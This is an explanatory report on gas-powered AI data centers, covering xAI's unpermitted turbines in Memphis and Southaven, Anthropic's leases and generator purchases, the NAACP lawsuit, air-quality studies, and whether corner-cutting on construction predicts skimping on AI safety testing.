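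Microsoft's best-documented gas project is in Vineland, New Jersey. In September 2025, Microsoft agreed to pay the cloud company Nebius $17.4 billion over five years for computing capacity there. Nebius was to deliver the capacity in nine stages, seven of which depended on a 400-megawatt on-site gas plant. By June 2026, the project was behind schedule because Nebius was struggling to get an air permit.

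The contract works out to about $290 million a month, so Nebius had a strong financial reason to get the plant running. Like Oracle, Nebius turned to fuel cells, signing a ten-year deal in May with the same manufacturer, Bloom Energy. Thomas thinks the equipment will probably go to Vineland.

Microsoft has also signed up for 1.35 gigawatts at the Monarch campus in West Virginia, which will run entirely on gas engines and batteries. Amazon's data centers will get electricity from a 7.5-gigawatt gas plant in Texas, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom*. Analysts often have to piece together clues to identify the technology company behind such a project.

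### Anthropic's data centers and its lease from SpaceX

Anthropic has mostly rented its computing, through cloud services from Amazon and Google and contracts for space in data centers that other companies build. In November 2025 it announced a $50 billion plan for custom-built data centers in Texas and New York with the cloud company Fluidstack. Satellite analysis by the research group Epoch AI suggests that one building at its site in Barker, New York, started operating in May 2026. Anthropic has also reportedly contracted for 350 megawatts in Nueces County, Texas, and about 460 megawatts at Monarch, the gas-powered campus where Microsoft is a customer. The Monarch deal is worth about $45 billion over six years, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* (2026).

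Anthropic's most criticized deal is with SpaceX, xAI's parent. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all the computing capacity at Colossus 1 in Memphis (Wittenberg, 2026, *Anthropic moves into Musk's Memphis data center*). The next day, the software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026) that the site had a "particularly bad environmental record".

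By then, the unpermitted turbines at Colossus 1 seem to have been gone for months, so Anthropic benefited from xAI's shortcut without relying on those turbines.

Anthropic has since also taken capacity at Colossus 2, which is harder to defend. Colossus 2 gets power from the Southaven plant, where xAI was still running temporary turbines without permits during the NAACP's lawsuit. Anthropic doesn't operate the turbines, and the NAACP hasn't sued it. But the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic pays in rent gives SpaceX a good reason to keep supplying the electricity.

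Either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice, according to the investment research firm PitchBook (2026). Anthropic could therefore leave if it objected strongly enough to the turbines, but PitchBook estimates that an emergency move would cost it $3 billion to $5 billion, or about two and a half to four months' rent.

### Anthropic's gas generators

Anthropic has also agreed to buy 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators for $3.4 billion, according to a Financial Times report described by Hong (2026) in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*. The seller, OnePWR Solutions, had ordered the generators from Caterpillar, and Anthropic took over the orders. The seller's adviser had identified the buyer only as a "frontier AI lab". The Financial Times called the deal the largest direct investment in power equipment by an AI company.

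The generators cost $2 million per megawatt, including help with engineering and construction. Thomas estimates that an AI data center can bring in $10 million to $12 million per megawatt a year, so the generators would cost about ten weeks of revenue. This largely explains why developers will pay extra for quick power. It also suggests that many could afford better pollution controls, if installing them didn't cause much delay.

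Anthropic discussed its dependence on gas in its S-1, the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, and warned investors about volatile fuel prices and growing competition for gas and pipeline space. In an amended version from November 2, it said it would pay the fuel costs at some planned data centers powered by on-site gas, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (2026).

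Anthropic was an insignificant buyer of on-site gas power in June 2026 but one of the largest by October, according to *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026).

### How much carbon dioxide Anthropic might emit

The Better Data Center Project estimates that generating electricity for Anthropic's data centers could emit 17 million to 38 million metric tons of carbon dioxide in 2028, with a middle estimate of 32 million. Of the 15 gigawatts of computing that Anthropic had under contract in October 2026, the group found that between 5.9 and 9.6 gigawatts were tied to particular sites. It then worked out how each site would get its power. About 2.5 gigawatts would come from on-site gas and the rest from the grid.

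For electricity from the grid, the group counted the power plants likely to generate more because of the new demand. It did not count existing wind and solar farms, because they would have produced the same electricity anyway. On this basis, about 87% of Anthropic's power in 2028 would come from gas and 11% from coal.

The biggest uncertainty is how much of their capacity the data centers will use. If all 9.6 gigawatts ran at full power for a year, emissions would be about 40 million tons at the rate the group calculated. The middle estimate corresponds to about 80% use, and the lowest to a little over 40%. Construction delays would also reduce the total, but the estimate leaves out contracts that aren't tied to a known site, so Anthropic's full emissions could be higher.

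Counting only the plants that respond to new demand is a sensible way to estimate the emissions Anthropic's growth will add, but it works less well for comparing Anthropic with other companies. The group points out that Anthropic's emissions in 2028 could exceed the combined 2025 emissions of Google, Microsoft and Meta from purchased electricity, which were about 33 million tons. But those companies' figures use the average emissions of their local grids and leave out the fuel they burn on site. If all of Anthropic's electricity had the average emissions of the US grid, the middle estimate would fall from 32 million tons to about 23 million. Even the 32 million is slightly below the three companies' total, so Anthropic would exceed it only in the upper part of the estimated range.

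The group found that simple-cycle turbines and piston engines make up 80% of the on-site capacity serving Anthropic. It found no public commitment by Anthropic to buy renewable power in the United States, although the company has deals involving renewables in Norway and Canada. Anthropic says it is working to "broaden our energy mix with geothermal, wind, solar, and emerging technologies".

### Whether Anthropic pollutes more than xAI

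On November 9, 2026, the advocacy group Climate Power published *Anthropic Is Now a Worse-Polluting Data Center Company Than Elon Musk*, which said the group's tracker showed that Anthropic now had a larger air pollution footprint than xAI and SpaceX. The group's president, Lori Lodes, said Anthropic had been one of the cleaner companies when the tracking began.

The claim is plausible if it refers to totals, because Anthropic has contracts for several times as much power as xAI had near Memphis. But that doesn't mean Anthropic treats its neighbors worse, since a company with many data centers can have a larger total footprint than a smaller one that takes less care at each site. The generators in the $3.4 billion purchase that prompted the claim also can't have polluted anything yet, because they will become available over the next two years.

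At Colossus, SpaceX's turbines emit exhaust that residents of Southaven breathe, and Anthropic uses much of the computing. This complicates comparisons between developers, because all of those emissions would count as SpaceX's if assigned by owner, but many would count as Anthropic's if assigned by customer.

### Who pays for the electricity grid

Data centers can raise other customers' electricity bills. They may need new lines and substations, and utilities often spread the cost of these across all customers. They also add to demand, which raises the price of power when supply is tight.

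In February 2026 Anthropic promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers, including the share that would normally fall on consumers. It also said it would try to bring enough new power generation online to match its use and, until then, pay for the effect of its demand on prices. It would invest in systems that cut its data centers' power use when the grid is under most strain. Microsoft and OpenAI had already made similar promises, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic promises to pay for electricity price increases*.

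Anthropic's promise is specific about who pays for what, but it has a large gap. It applies directly to data centers that Anthropic develops with partners for its own work. For capacity it leases in existing data centers, Anthropic says only that it is "exploring further ways" to address the effect on prices. The Colossus 1 lease, signed about three months after the promise, is covered only by that weaker statement.

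The promise is also mainly about electricity prices. Anthropic says it will address environmental impacts, but the only specific measure it lists is water-efficient cooling. A gas plant counts as new power generation, so the $3.4 billion generator purchase could help Anthropic keep its promise on prices while increasing air pollution.

Off-grid plants don't fully protect consumers' budgets, either. They burn gas, which about 60% of American households also use for heating and cooking. Matthias Fripp of the research group Energy Innovation warned that the extra demand could raise those households' gas bills, Newsroom America reports.

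In 2025 AEP Ohio, a utility, began requiring data centers to pay for 12 years for at least 85% of the capacity they request, even if they use less. This protects other customers from paying for lines that nobody needs. It also gives developers a reason to build their own gas plants, and Thomas thinks it partly explains that trend in Ohio. Meta told local officials in Bowling Green in January 2025 that it would pay for millions of dollars' worth of substations and transmission lines.

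### The main sites compared

The table lists the main sites and, for comparison, xAI's. Capacities and construction status come mostly from Thomas' June 2026 review.

| Developer | Site | Power source | Permits and progress | Payments and promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Memphis and Southaven | Gas turbines, some with SCR | Ran temporary turbines without permits; has permits for permanent ones | Built a sound wall; paused a promised water plant |
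| OpenAI | Abilene, Texas | Gas turbines, about 1 GW planned; grid later | 360 MW ready in January 2026 | Company-wide promise on electricity costs |
| OpenAI and Oracle | Shackelford County, Texas | 2.58 GW of gas engines | Data center under construction | OpenAI's promise on electricity costs |
| OpenAI and Oracle | Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.45 GW of fuel cells, with about 92% less NOx than turbines | State blocked the gas pipeline | 1 GW of renewables by 2032 |
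| Meta | New Albany, Ohio | 400 MW of on-site gas, no grid | Due by third quarter of 2026 | Nuclear deals for later years |
| Meta | Richland Parish, Louisiana | 2.26 GW of combined-cycle gas from the utility | State approved the plants in August 2025 | 15-year contract with the utility |
| Google | Armstrong County, Texas | 933 MW of gas turbines | Planned for 2027 | No public commitment to buy the plant's power as of June 2026 |
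| Microsoft | Vineland, New Jersey | 400 MW of gas engines; fuel cells may replace them | Delayed by the air permit | Company-wide promise on electricity costs |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | Mason County, West Virginia | 2 GW of gas engines, no grid | Power expected in 2027 | Both companies' promises on electricity costs |
| Amazon | Texas | 7.5 GW gas plant | Planned | Analysts had to infer some companies' links to such plants |
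| Anthropic | Colossus 1 and 2 | xAI's power supply | Rented from SpaceX since May 2026 | "Exploring" ways to offset price effects of leased capacity |

Only four of the 59 on-site projects in Thomas' review were operating in June 2026. Two were xAI's, and the others were Abilene and a 132-megawatt plant in Virginia. The rest had not yet had the chance to run without a permit, so comparing developers will be more informative in 2027 and 2028, when many more projects are due to start.

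The delays in New Jersey and New Mexico are better evidence. In both places the state held up a project worth billions of dollars, and the companies lost time and switched to cleaner equipment. In Mississippi, the state told xAI within four days that it could go ahead. The regulators may therefore explain part of the difference, since nobody knows what Nebius would have done if New Jersey had told it the same thing.

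### Choosing states with lighter rules

Developers have some choice over which regulators they face. Five states, most of them Republican-leaning, have 83% of the planned on-site capacity that Thomas identified. Light regulation explains some of this pattern, and so does cheap local gas, since the leaders include Texas, Ohio and Pennsylvania.

Ohio passed a law in 2025 that lets developers get approval for an on-site power plant in 45 days. It requires no public notice, hearing or consultation with local officials. The same year, New Mexico passed a law that lets on-site power systems avoid the state's renewable energy requirements. New Mexico's Doña Ana County approved $165 billion in bonds and a 30-year property tax break for Project Jupiter. In Wyoming, some developers have put their projects in existing industrial parks to avoid an 18-month state review.

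All of this is lawful, but the Wyoming case still fits the definition of corner-cutting fairly well, because the developer saves a year and a half by skipping a review meant to protect other people. A developer that uses Ohio's fast track skips less, because the legislature removed the public hearing for everyone. Even so, the neighbors may not learn about the plant until construction starts.

### Construction workers

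Fast construction can also put workers at risk. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, publishes its inspections, citations and death investigations under the name of the employer, which at a data center site is usually a contractor or subcontractor. If an electrician died while wiring a building for Meta or OpenAI, the case would normally appear under the electrical firm's name.

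OSHA can also cite the general contractor if that company controls conditions on the site. The AI developer may have set the deadline without employing anyone there. To compare developers on worker safety, someone would have to identify every contractor at each site and match the inspections by address and date.

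## The case that building fast was justified

xAI's defenders don't accept that it cut corners in Memphis and Southaven. As they see it, the company needed electricity sooner than the grid could supply it, and regulators told it that temporary turbines needed no permit. They add that the neighbors' air hardly changed, while the region gained tax revenue and the country gained an AI system that its armed forces now use.

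### The argument for speed

xAI faced a real shortage of grid power. *We Are the Last of the Forgotten* (Chow, 2025) reports that in August 2024 the Memphis utility said xAI could have 50 megawatts, about a third of what the company wanted. Musk had started xAI several years behind his competitors, and waiting for the utility would have put it further behind.

Officials on both sides of the state line accepted the turbines as temporary. In October 2026 Mississippi's regulator still said they complied with state rules, as Lin (2026) reported in *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*. A company with that assurance in writing could reasonably feel wronged when a private group sues it.

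Memphis also needed the money. Shelby County, which includes the city, led the nation in population decline in 2024. Electrolux, the previous owner of the Colossus 1 building, had received $188 million in subsidies, then announced after six years that it would close the plant and lay off 500 people. xAI didn't ask for a break on its property taxes, which forecasters put at $25 million a year or more. The mayor proposed spending a quarter of that within five miles of the data centers. xAI also agreed to pay for renovations at four schools.

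Mississippi Governor Tate Reeves values xAI's investment at $20 billion. He expects it to create thousands of jobs and keep other customers' electricity rates from rising, according to Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit*.

Many of these figures come from people with a stake in the project. The Greater Memphis Chamber of Commerce, xAI's most vocal local defender, counts xAI as its biggest investor and has named its main conference room after the company. The Chamber advertised the water-recycling plant as one of the project's benefits, but xAI later paused it. The property taxes are more dependable because xAI owes them by law.

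The argument's weak point is that a grid shortage explains why xAI needed turbines but not why it needed them without permits. xAI got the permit for its permanent Southaven plant in 201 days. If it had applied for a permit for the temporary turbines on the day it first emailed the regulator about them, and waited just as long, it could have started installing them in mid-February 2026 instead of August 2025. Six months is a long time in this industry, and the delay would have cost xAI a lot of revenue, but far less than having no data center at all.

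### The Justice Department's attempt to end the lawsuit

On June 15, 2026, the Justice Department asked Judge Brown to let the United States join the NAACP's lawsuit and then dismiss it permanently. It wanted to join as a plaintiff because a plaintiff can drop a case freely until the defendant files an answer, which xAI hadn't yet done.

The department made two legal arguments in *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026). The first was that the government's right under the Clean Air Act to join a citizen suit at any time must include a right to end the suit. The department reasoned that Congress made government agencies the main enforcers and gave private groups only a supporting role.

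The department's second argument was constitutional and close to xAI's own. Any penalties would go to the US Treasury rather than the neighbors, so the department said the NAACP was doing the president's job. It urged Brown to read the Act in a way that avoided the conflict.

Neither argument depends on xAI having obeyed the law. The department claimed the power to drop the case even if xAI had violated the Act. It also stressed that EPA has the final say over air pollution and can overrule a state, which works against xAI's simplest defense, that the state gave its approval.

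The Justice Department attached a declaration from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, who called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security". Stanley wrote that only four proprietary AI models could support national security work, and that only three, including Grok, were suited to critical operations on secret and top-secret networks. He credited Grok with helping US forces send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury. *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the declaration disclosed Grok's role in the Iran war.

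In the other attachment, a letter dated May 29, Reeves warned that shutting down the turbines would cause "an immediate and substantial disruption to the State's economy" and upset the balance between state and federal authority.

Outside lawyers were skeptical. Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program pointed out that no court had ever adopted the government's central argument. Greenberg Traurig noted that enforcement discretion normally means choosing how to respond when someone breaks a rule. Here the regulators had never required a permit, which is a different kind of decision.

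Brown said at a conference in August that she intended to refuse. The government appealed on September 18 without waiting for her written order, calling the lack of one a "constructive denial", according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). The Fifth Circuit appeals court declined to pause the case.

On October 19, Brown let the government join the lawsuit but refused to let it end the case. She wrote that Congress meant people to be able to sue when governments decline to enforce the Act "for whatever reason". Under the Act, officials can block such a suit only by bringing their own case and pursuing it diligently. Moltzen (2026) reports in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* that EPA has brought no case against xAI.

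Judge Brown found no "fairly possible" reading of the Act that would let the government dismiss a citizen suit on its own, and she didn't share the government's constitutional doubts, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). She called the national security rationale irrelevant to the motion. The Justice Department had told her that courts shouldn't review its reasons.

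Her reading of the Act looks sound. Congress can give the government this power explicitly, as it did in the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue over fraud against the government but also lets the government dismiss their cases.

On October 23 the government, still trying to stop the lawsuit, filed a claim in it against the NAACP, asking Brown to declare that the case "cannot proceed against the objection of the United States". The government may do better on appeal. In a 2024 case against ExxonMobil, eight Fifth Circuit judges worried that citizen suits could usurp the executive's role. Seven disagreed, partly because the government supported that suit.

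### Whether the military needs these turbines

National security could still matter when Brown considers the NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction, because she then has to weigh the public interest.

Stanley wrote that many military tools would suffer if a shortage of energy or spare computing kept the Pentagon from using and upgrading the government version of Grok. He is well placed to know what the military uses, but not necessarily whether SpaceX would run short. The company rents all of Colossus 1 and some of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. Colossus 1 runs on about a dozen on-site turbines and about 300 megawatts of grid power, according to the Nashville public radio station WPLN. An order against the Southaven turbines wouldn't affect that supply.

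SpaceX can end Anthropic's contract on 90 days' notice. It could probably keep the military's Grok running by taking back some of the capacity it rents out, although it would lose the rent. Training new versions takes far more computing power than running an existing one for a single customer, so Stanley's argument is stronger for future versions of Grok than for the one the military has now.

The argument also does little to justify the original decision in Memphis, because xAI was running turbines there by August 2024 and announced its Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, in July 2025. If the military now needs the Southaven plant urgently, the government has a good reason to speed up the permits or help pay for pollution controls, but that need alone doesn't justify running the turbines without permits or pollution controls.

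### What studies of Memphis air found

The case for building fast is much stronger if the turbines did little harm. Four studies examined the air around Colossus 1, and most of the results were reassuring, but none of the studies included long-term measurements at ground level. The neighborhoods closest to the site had no permanent air monitors.

Chunrong Jia, a professor at the University of Memphis, released the first study in the spring of 2025. The mayor's administration had asked for it, and Jia did the work unpaid. He took the emissions figures from xAI's permit application and used a computer to model how the pollution would spread. Hardiman's *Professor says xAI turbines don’t affect air quality* reports his finding that the turbines did not threaten local air quality if xAI's figures were right.

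But the application covered 15 turbines, and xAI had more than 30 on site. The county later capped those 15 at 87 tons of NOx a year. Chow cites an estimate, based on manufacturers' data, that all 35 could have emitted 1,200 to 2,000 tons a year. If Jia's inputs were close to the county's later cap, his model left out most of the NOx the site could produce. Jia conceded that there was "huge uncertainty", partly because he had to rely on xAI's data.

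University of Memphis researchers later added two kinds of measurements in The Conversation's *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*. In the model, fine particles, which can get deep into the lungs, rose by about 1% in an area that already exceeded the national limit. Satellite data from before and after September 1, 2024, showed no significant change in fine particles. A lab's measurements over two days in June 2025 also roughly matched the model for several pollutants, including nitrogen dioxide, the more harmful of the two main gases in NOx. The researchers concluded that the data center had made the air "only slightly worse".

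This is decent evidence about fine particles but weaker evidence about NOx, the turbines' main pollutant, because the satellite comparison didn't cover NOx and the lab measured it for only two days.

The data for those two days probably came from the City of Memphis' own tests, since the dates and pollutants match. If so, the researchers' confirmation and the city's reassurance rest on the same evidence. A contractor took samples for about 12 hours at a time on June 13 and 16, 2025, in Boxtown, Whitehaven and downtown. The city announced that it found "no dangerous levels" of pollutants, but called the results "only a snapshot in time", as MLK50 (2025) reported. xAI welcomed the results.

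The tests did not measure ozone, one of the main reasons to worry about NOx. The Memphis Flyer reported that SELC, one of the NAACP's legal teams, called ozone a major problem in the Memphis area. Ozone forms over several hours in sunlight, often miles downwind, so three samplers near the ground for two days would have been a poor test of the turbines' effect on ozone levels even if they had measured them. The placement was also questionable, since the contractor tied the City Hall sampler to a pole under the building's overhang, according to the City of Memphis' *Area Air Monitoring Results* (2025).

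For the least reassuring study, TIME magazine asked Joshua Fu and Zhixu Sun of the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, to compare nitrogen dioxide levels over South Memphis before and after June 2024. They used satellite data from NASA and the European Space Agency and adjusted for the weather. Average levels rose by 3%. Peak levels rose by 79% immediately around the data center and by 9% in Boxtown.

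The 79% figure compares the highest hourly readings from the two periods, so a single unusual hour could account for much of the increase. Satellites also measure nitrogen dioxide through a tall column of air, not just at street level where people breathe it. Fu and Sun noted that traffic and a nearby gas power plant may have contributed. But some of that plant's extra output was for xAI, since the Tennessee Valley Authority allocated about 13% of its capacity to the company in 2024.

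The four studies conflict less than the headlines about them do. Average pollution around Colossus 1 probably rose only a little, but short spikes close to the site may have become worse. People with asthma can react to such brief exposure.

The air in South Memphis was already bad. Small community monitors at three sites there recorded average fine-particle levels above EPA's annual standard, according to News From The States, though regulators don't accept such monitors as official evidence. The readings can't show how much xAI added. Alexis Humphreys, a Boxtown resident, told Chow that in July 2025 she had her first severe asthma attack in 15 years, but nobody can trace one attack to a particular source.

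### Why Southaven could be different

All four studies describe the air before xAI started the Southaven turbines in August 2025, so they can't show how those turbines affect it. The Southaven plant also has different neighbors, and its 59 turbines had more than three times the capacity of the 35 in Memphis. The University of Memphis researchers cautioned that changing the equipment would probably change the emissions.

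There are two main estimates of how much NOx the plant could emit when it had 59 turbines. WPLN reports a total of about 4,400 tons a year, based on xAI's own emissions data. An analyst at the Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group, identified the turbine models from aerial images and estimated about 5,300 tons. The lower figure is about 50 times the NOx limit for the 15 permitted turbines at Colossus 1.

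WPLN's conclusion that the Southaven turbines produce more NOx than any other facility in Tennessee, Mississippi or Arkansas is too strong, because it compares the turbines' potential emissions with other plants' actual emissions. The Cumberland coal plant in Tennessee released 3,921 tons in a year, and the turbines would have to produce 74% to 89% of their potential emissions to match it. Outsiders with thermal cameras have counted the running turbines twice, and only about half were on each time.

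At half their potential, the turbines would emit 2,200 to 2,650 tons a year. Cumberland would still rank first, but Southaven would be far above the 250-ton threshold for a major source.

How much pollution people inhale depends on the wind, the height and heat of the exhaust, how far away they live and how much time they spend outdoors, so even a perfect emissions figure wouldn't show it. Regulators base permits on potential emissions because they have to decide before a plant runs. To find out how much harm a plant did, researchers need measurements near homes, ideally from before and after it started running.

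Air quality measurements from Mississippi are limited. The state met all the national air standards under EPA's current designations, according to the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality's *MS Air Quality Report 2025* (2026). But the report covers 2025, when the plant operated for five months at most and had no more than 27 turbines. Scientific American reported that community monitors near the plant later recorded fine particle levels above EPA's daily standard about a third of the time over four months, though the monitors couldn't distinguish the plant's pollution from that of other sources.

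Researchers at EmPower Analytics Group estimated that the permanent Southaven plant's 41 turbines would cause $30 million to $44 million in health damage a year, according to the blog Live in the Future. SELC commissioned the study, so it isn't neutral. The temporary turbines could emit about ten times as much NOx as the permanent plant's permit allows, so their yearly health damage is probably greater, though not necessarily ten times greater.

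The plant's carbon dioxide affects everyone. SELC calculated that the 59 turbines would release the equivalent of 7 to 8 million tons a year if they ran full time. Cumberland released about 9.4 million tons in 2023.

### Who gains and who bears the cost

SpaceX and its customers gain the most from building fast. Memphis gains tax revenue, and Mississippi expects jobs. The neighbors get some of these benefits, but they also get the exhaust and the noise. At least ten schools are within two miles of the Southaven plant.

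Boxtown, which freed slaves founded after the Civil War, is still mostly Black and has a median income of $37,000. Reuters reported in *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) that the Southaven plant also does the most harm to Black communities. Justin Pearson, who represents Boxtown in the state legislature, compared the offer of tax money for the neighborhood to a bribe. He told Chow that residents shouldn't have to accept pollution to get their potholes filled.

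It's unclear whether the region benefits overall. The expected $25 million a year in Memphis property taxes is slightly less than the low estimate of health damage from the permanent Southaven plant. The comparison is rough because the figures concern different sites and leave out jobs, other taxes and the temporary turbines. For the country as a whole, the benefits could well outweigh the harm, especially if Grok is as useful to the military as Stanley believes.

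A national benefit still wouldn't excuse skipping the permit. A government can take a family's land for a highway, but it has to follow a legal process and pay the family. xAI's neighbors got neither a legal process nor payment before the turbines started.

The permit process also reduces pollution, because it limits xAI's permanent plant to far less NOx than the temporary turbines could emit. xAI could have sought a permit for the temporary turbines and offered to put SCR on all of them, as it did on the smaller ones. It would have started later but still built the data center.

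## The argument from visible shortcuts to hidden ones, and the case against it

Some people suspect that a company willing to run turbines without a permit would also be willing to skip safety tests on its models. For them the turbines are a sample of how the company behaves when care takes time. The argument for this kind of carry-over goes roughly as follows:

1. AI developers under pressure to move fast have left other people with costs at their data centers, where outsiders could see it happening.
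2. The same pressure affects their safety work.
3. Outsiders can see much less of the safety work, so a developer that skimps on it is less likely to get caught.
4. Therefore developers probably skimp on safety at least as much as they do on their data centers.

The events in Memphis and Southaven support the claim about visible shortcuts, at least for xAI, and safety work is harder to see than data center construction. It's less clear that the same pressure affects both.

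The words "at least as much" are also doubtful, because they assume that developers behave better when people are watching. xAI added about 36 turbines after the NAACP had sued it, with satellites overhead and reporters flying drones. If publicity made so little difference in Southaven, secrecy may not make the company's safety work much worse. (This isn't very reassuring about xAI.)

### Who argues this way

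Few critics make the whole argument. *xAI Brings the “Move Fast and Break Things” Mindset to Memphis* (2025), an article on a clean energy group's website, comes closest. Its author attended a public hearing on the turbines and left wondering what the hurry was. It blames one mindset for both the turbines and the danger, which the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has warned about, that people could lose control of advanced AI.

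It also points out that Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014 and signed a letter in 2023 calling for a pause of at least six months in AI development. By 2025 his project lead in Memphis was describing a "maniacal sense of urgency". Musk's worries about AI evidently didn't slow his company down. But the article has no evidence about how xAI tests its models, so its argument connects the visible shortcuts to hidden ones only through a shared attitude.

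Ketan Joshi, a climate writer who used to work in the wind industry, thinks the problem goes well beyond Musk. A week after Anthropic leased Colossus 1, he wrote in *Why Anthropic’s ultra-dirty deal shouldn’t surprise you at all* (2026) that "most apples are bad apples" and blamed "panic and impatience" for the worst effects of data center growth. He noted that Anthropic had urged the US government in July 2025 to set a target for new gas generation. He also criticized the company for not publishing formal figures on its energy use and emissions, which Google, Microsoft and Meta do publish.

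Panic and impatience could obviously affect safety tests too. Joshi doesn't say so, however, and his essay is about climate and pollution.

Other critics of Anthropic also don't extend their criticism to AI safety. Climate Power said that the company "cannot claim to be the responsible alternative while following Musk's polluting playbook". The newsletter Climate Insiders complained similarly about the lease, calling Anthropic the "responsible alternative" to xAI. In *Even the 'good guys' of AI are locking in fossil fuels*, Yoder (2026) asked why a company that claims to develop AI safely says so little about its effect on the climate.

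These critics accuse Anthropic of inconsistency. They argue that a responsible company should also take responsibility for its exhaust, so they could be right even if Anthropic's safety tests were excellent.

The author Naomi Klein starts with the race rather than the shortcuts. In an interview in AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), she discusses the idea that an AI "arms race" is incompatible with sustainability goals. If it is, the race helps explain the gas plants, but it still might not affect safety tests.

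### The multitask model

The best theoretical support for carry-over is a 1991 paper by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. They studied a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If a school pays its teachers for high test scores, for example, they will spend more time on what the test covers and less on curiosity or clear thinking. The teachers care about their students as much as before, but an hour spent on anything the test leaves out now costs them part of a bonus.

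A simplified version of the model shows how this works. A worker puts effort t₁ into a task the employer can measure and t₂ into one it can't. The employer pays a bonus b for each unit of t₁. The worker also cares about both tasks for their own sake, by an amount m. Effort is tiring, and its cost is ½t₁² + ½t₂² + k·t₁·t₂, where k measures how much the tasks get in each other's way. The worker does best by choosing:

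t₁ = m/(1 + k) + b/(1 − k²)

t₂ = m/(1 + k) − k·b/(1 − k²)

If m is 3 and k is 0.5, a worker with no bonus puts 2 units of effort into each task. A bonus of 1 raises effort on the measured task to about 3.3 and cuts effort on the other to about 1.3. With a bonus of 3, the worker puts 6 units into the measured task and none into the other, though the worker still cares about both as much as before.

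Speed is the part of an AI developer's work that outsiders can easily measure. Investors and customers can see when a data center opens and how capable a new model is, and they pay for both, but they can't easily see how thoroughly the company looked for dangerous behavior. Holmström and Milgrom found that an employer who can measure only some of a worker's tasks may do better to weaken the bonus for those tasks, and sometimes to pay a flat salary. Nobody can weaken the reward for speed in this way for AI developers, because their customers and rivals set it.

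The model also supports the opposite worry, that good visible conduct hides poor conduct elsewhere. Lawsuits, drones and pollution trackers have made data center pollution easier to measure. A developer under this scrutiny would have more reason to clean up its power supply. If the money or the executives' time came out of safety work, its AI models would get less testing. Outsiders might see the cleaner air and wrongly conclude that the company was careful about everything.

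Anthropic's promises about electricity partly fit this pattern, since they are firmest on prices, which customers see on their monthly bills. A developer could do something similar in safety work by concentrating on the tests it reports in its system cards and neglecting checks that outsiders wouldn't notice were missing.

Which worry is right depends on k. If the same lawyers and the same habit of double-checking serve both tasks, k is negative, and rewarding one task improves the other. With k at −0.5 and m at 1, the worker again starts with 2 units of effort on each task, but a bonus of 1 raises measured effort to 3.3 and unmeasured effort to 2.7. In that case a clean data center is a good sign for safety. If the turbine engineers and the safety researchers share nothing, k is zero and the bonus has no effect on safety.

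No one seems to have estimated k for an AI developer, and it could differ between resources within one company. Turbines and safety tests may compete for the chief executive's attention, but the tests also need computing power, and a company that gets its electricity sooner has more chips to run them on.

### Why the two kinds of decision may differ

Different people make the decisions about data centers and about models, so a company whose builders are reckless could still have careful researchers. At xAI, Brent Mayo and a group of consultants dealt with the Mississippi regulator about the turbines. Researchers and managers decide when a model is ready, and most of them probably have no part in air permitting.

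The separation is weaker at the top, though, where the same few executives set the deadlines and the budgets. Musk treats the two subjects as separate. According to Willison, when Musk rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, he said he would provide computing to companies "taking the right steps to ensure it is good for humanity". Musk also reserved the right to take the computing back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. He set this condition while his own company was running dozens of unpermitted turbines across the state line.

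Data centers may reveal little about an AI developer's own habits, because contractors often build them. *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic’s IPO* (Worland, 2026) reports that AI companies have mostly relied on data centers that others built. Even xAI rents much of its equipment. The energy research firm Cleanview lists Solaris Energy Infrastructure as xAI's main turbine rental partner, with about 1,140 megawatts committed, two-thirds of Solaris' order book.

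But xAI itself proposed the exemption to the regulator and chose how many turbines to bring in, so although it rented the turbines, it didn't leave the permits to somebody else. The contractor objection is stronger for a company like Microsoft, which planned to buy computing from Nebius in New Jersey and never ran the power plant. It will get weaker for Anthropic, since Worland reports that competition is pushing the company toward its own data centers.

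Developers also have a selfish reason to test their models for failures that customers would notice, even when no regulator requires it. If a model leaks a customer's files or wrecks a customer's database, the customer may leave or sue. xAI has no similar reason to limit the exhaust from its turbines in Southaven, because it loses nothing when the exhaust harms its neighbors.

This protection gets weaker as the possible harm gets bigger. The stock market valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion after it went public in November 2026, according to Yoder. Its shareholders can't lose more than that, however much damage a model does to everyone else. In the worst accidents that safety researchers worry about, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims would be strangers to the company, so skipping a test would be much like leaving out a pollution control.

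Waiting for a safety test also costs a developer less than waiting for a power plant permit. A power plant without a permit can hold up every server that depends on it, while a safety test may hold up only one release. Waiting six months for a permit for its first 27 turbines would have cost xAI roughly $2.5 billion to $3 billion in revenue, going by Thomas' estimate of what a megawatt earns. A developer that holds back a new model for three weeks can keep selling the old one. It loses only the extra revenue the new model would have brought in, so it has much less reason to cheat.

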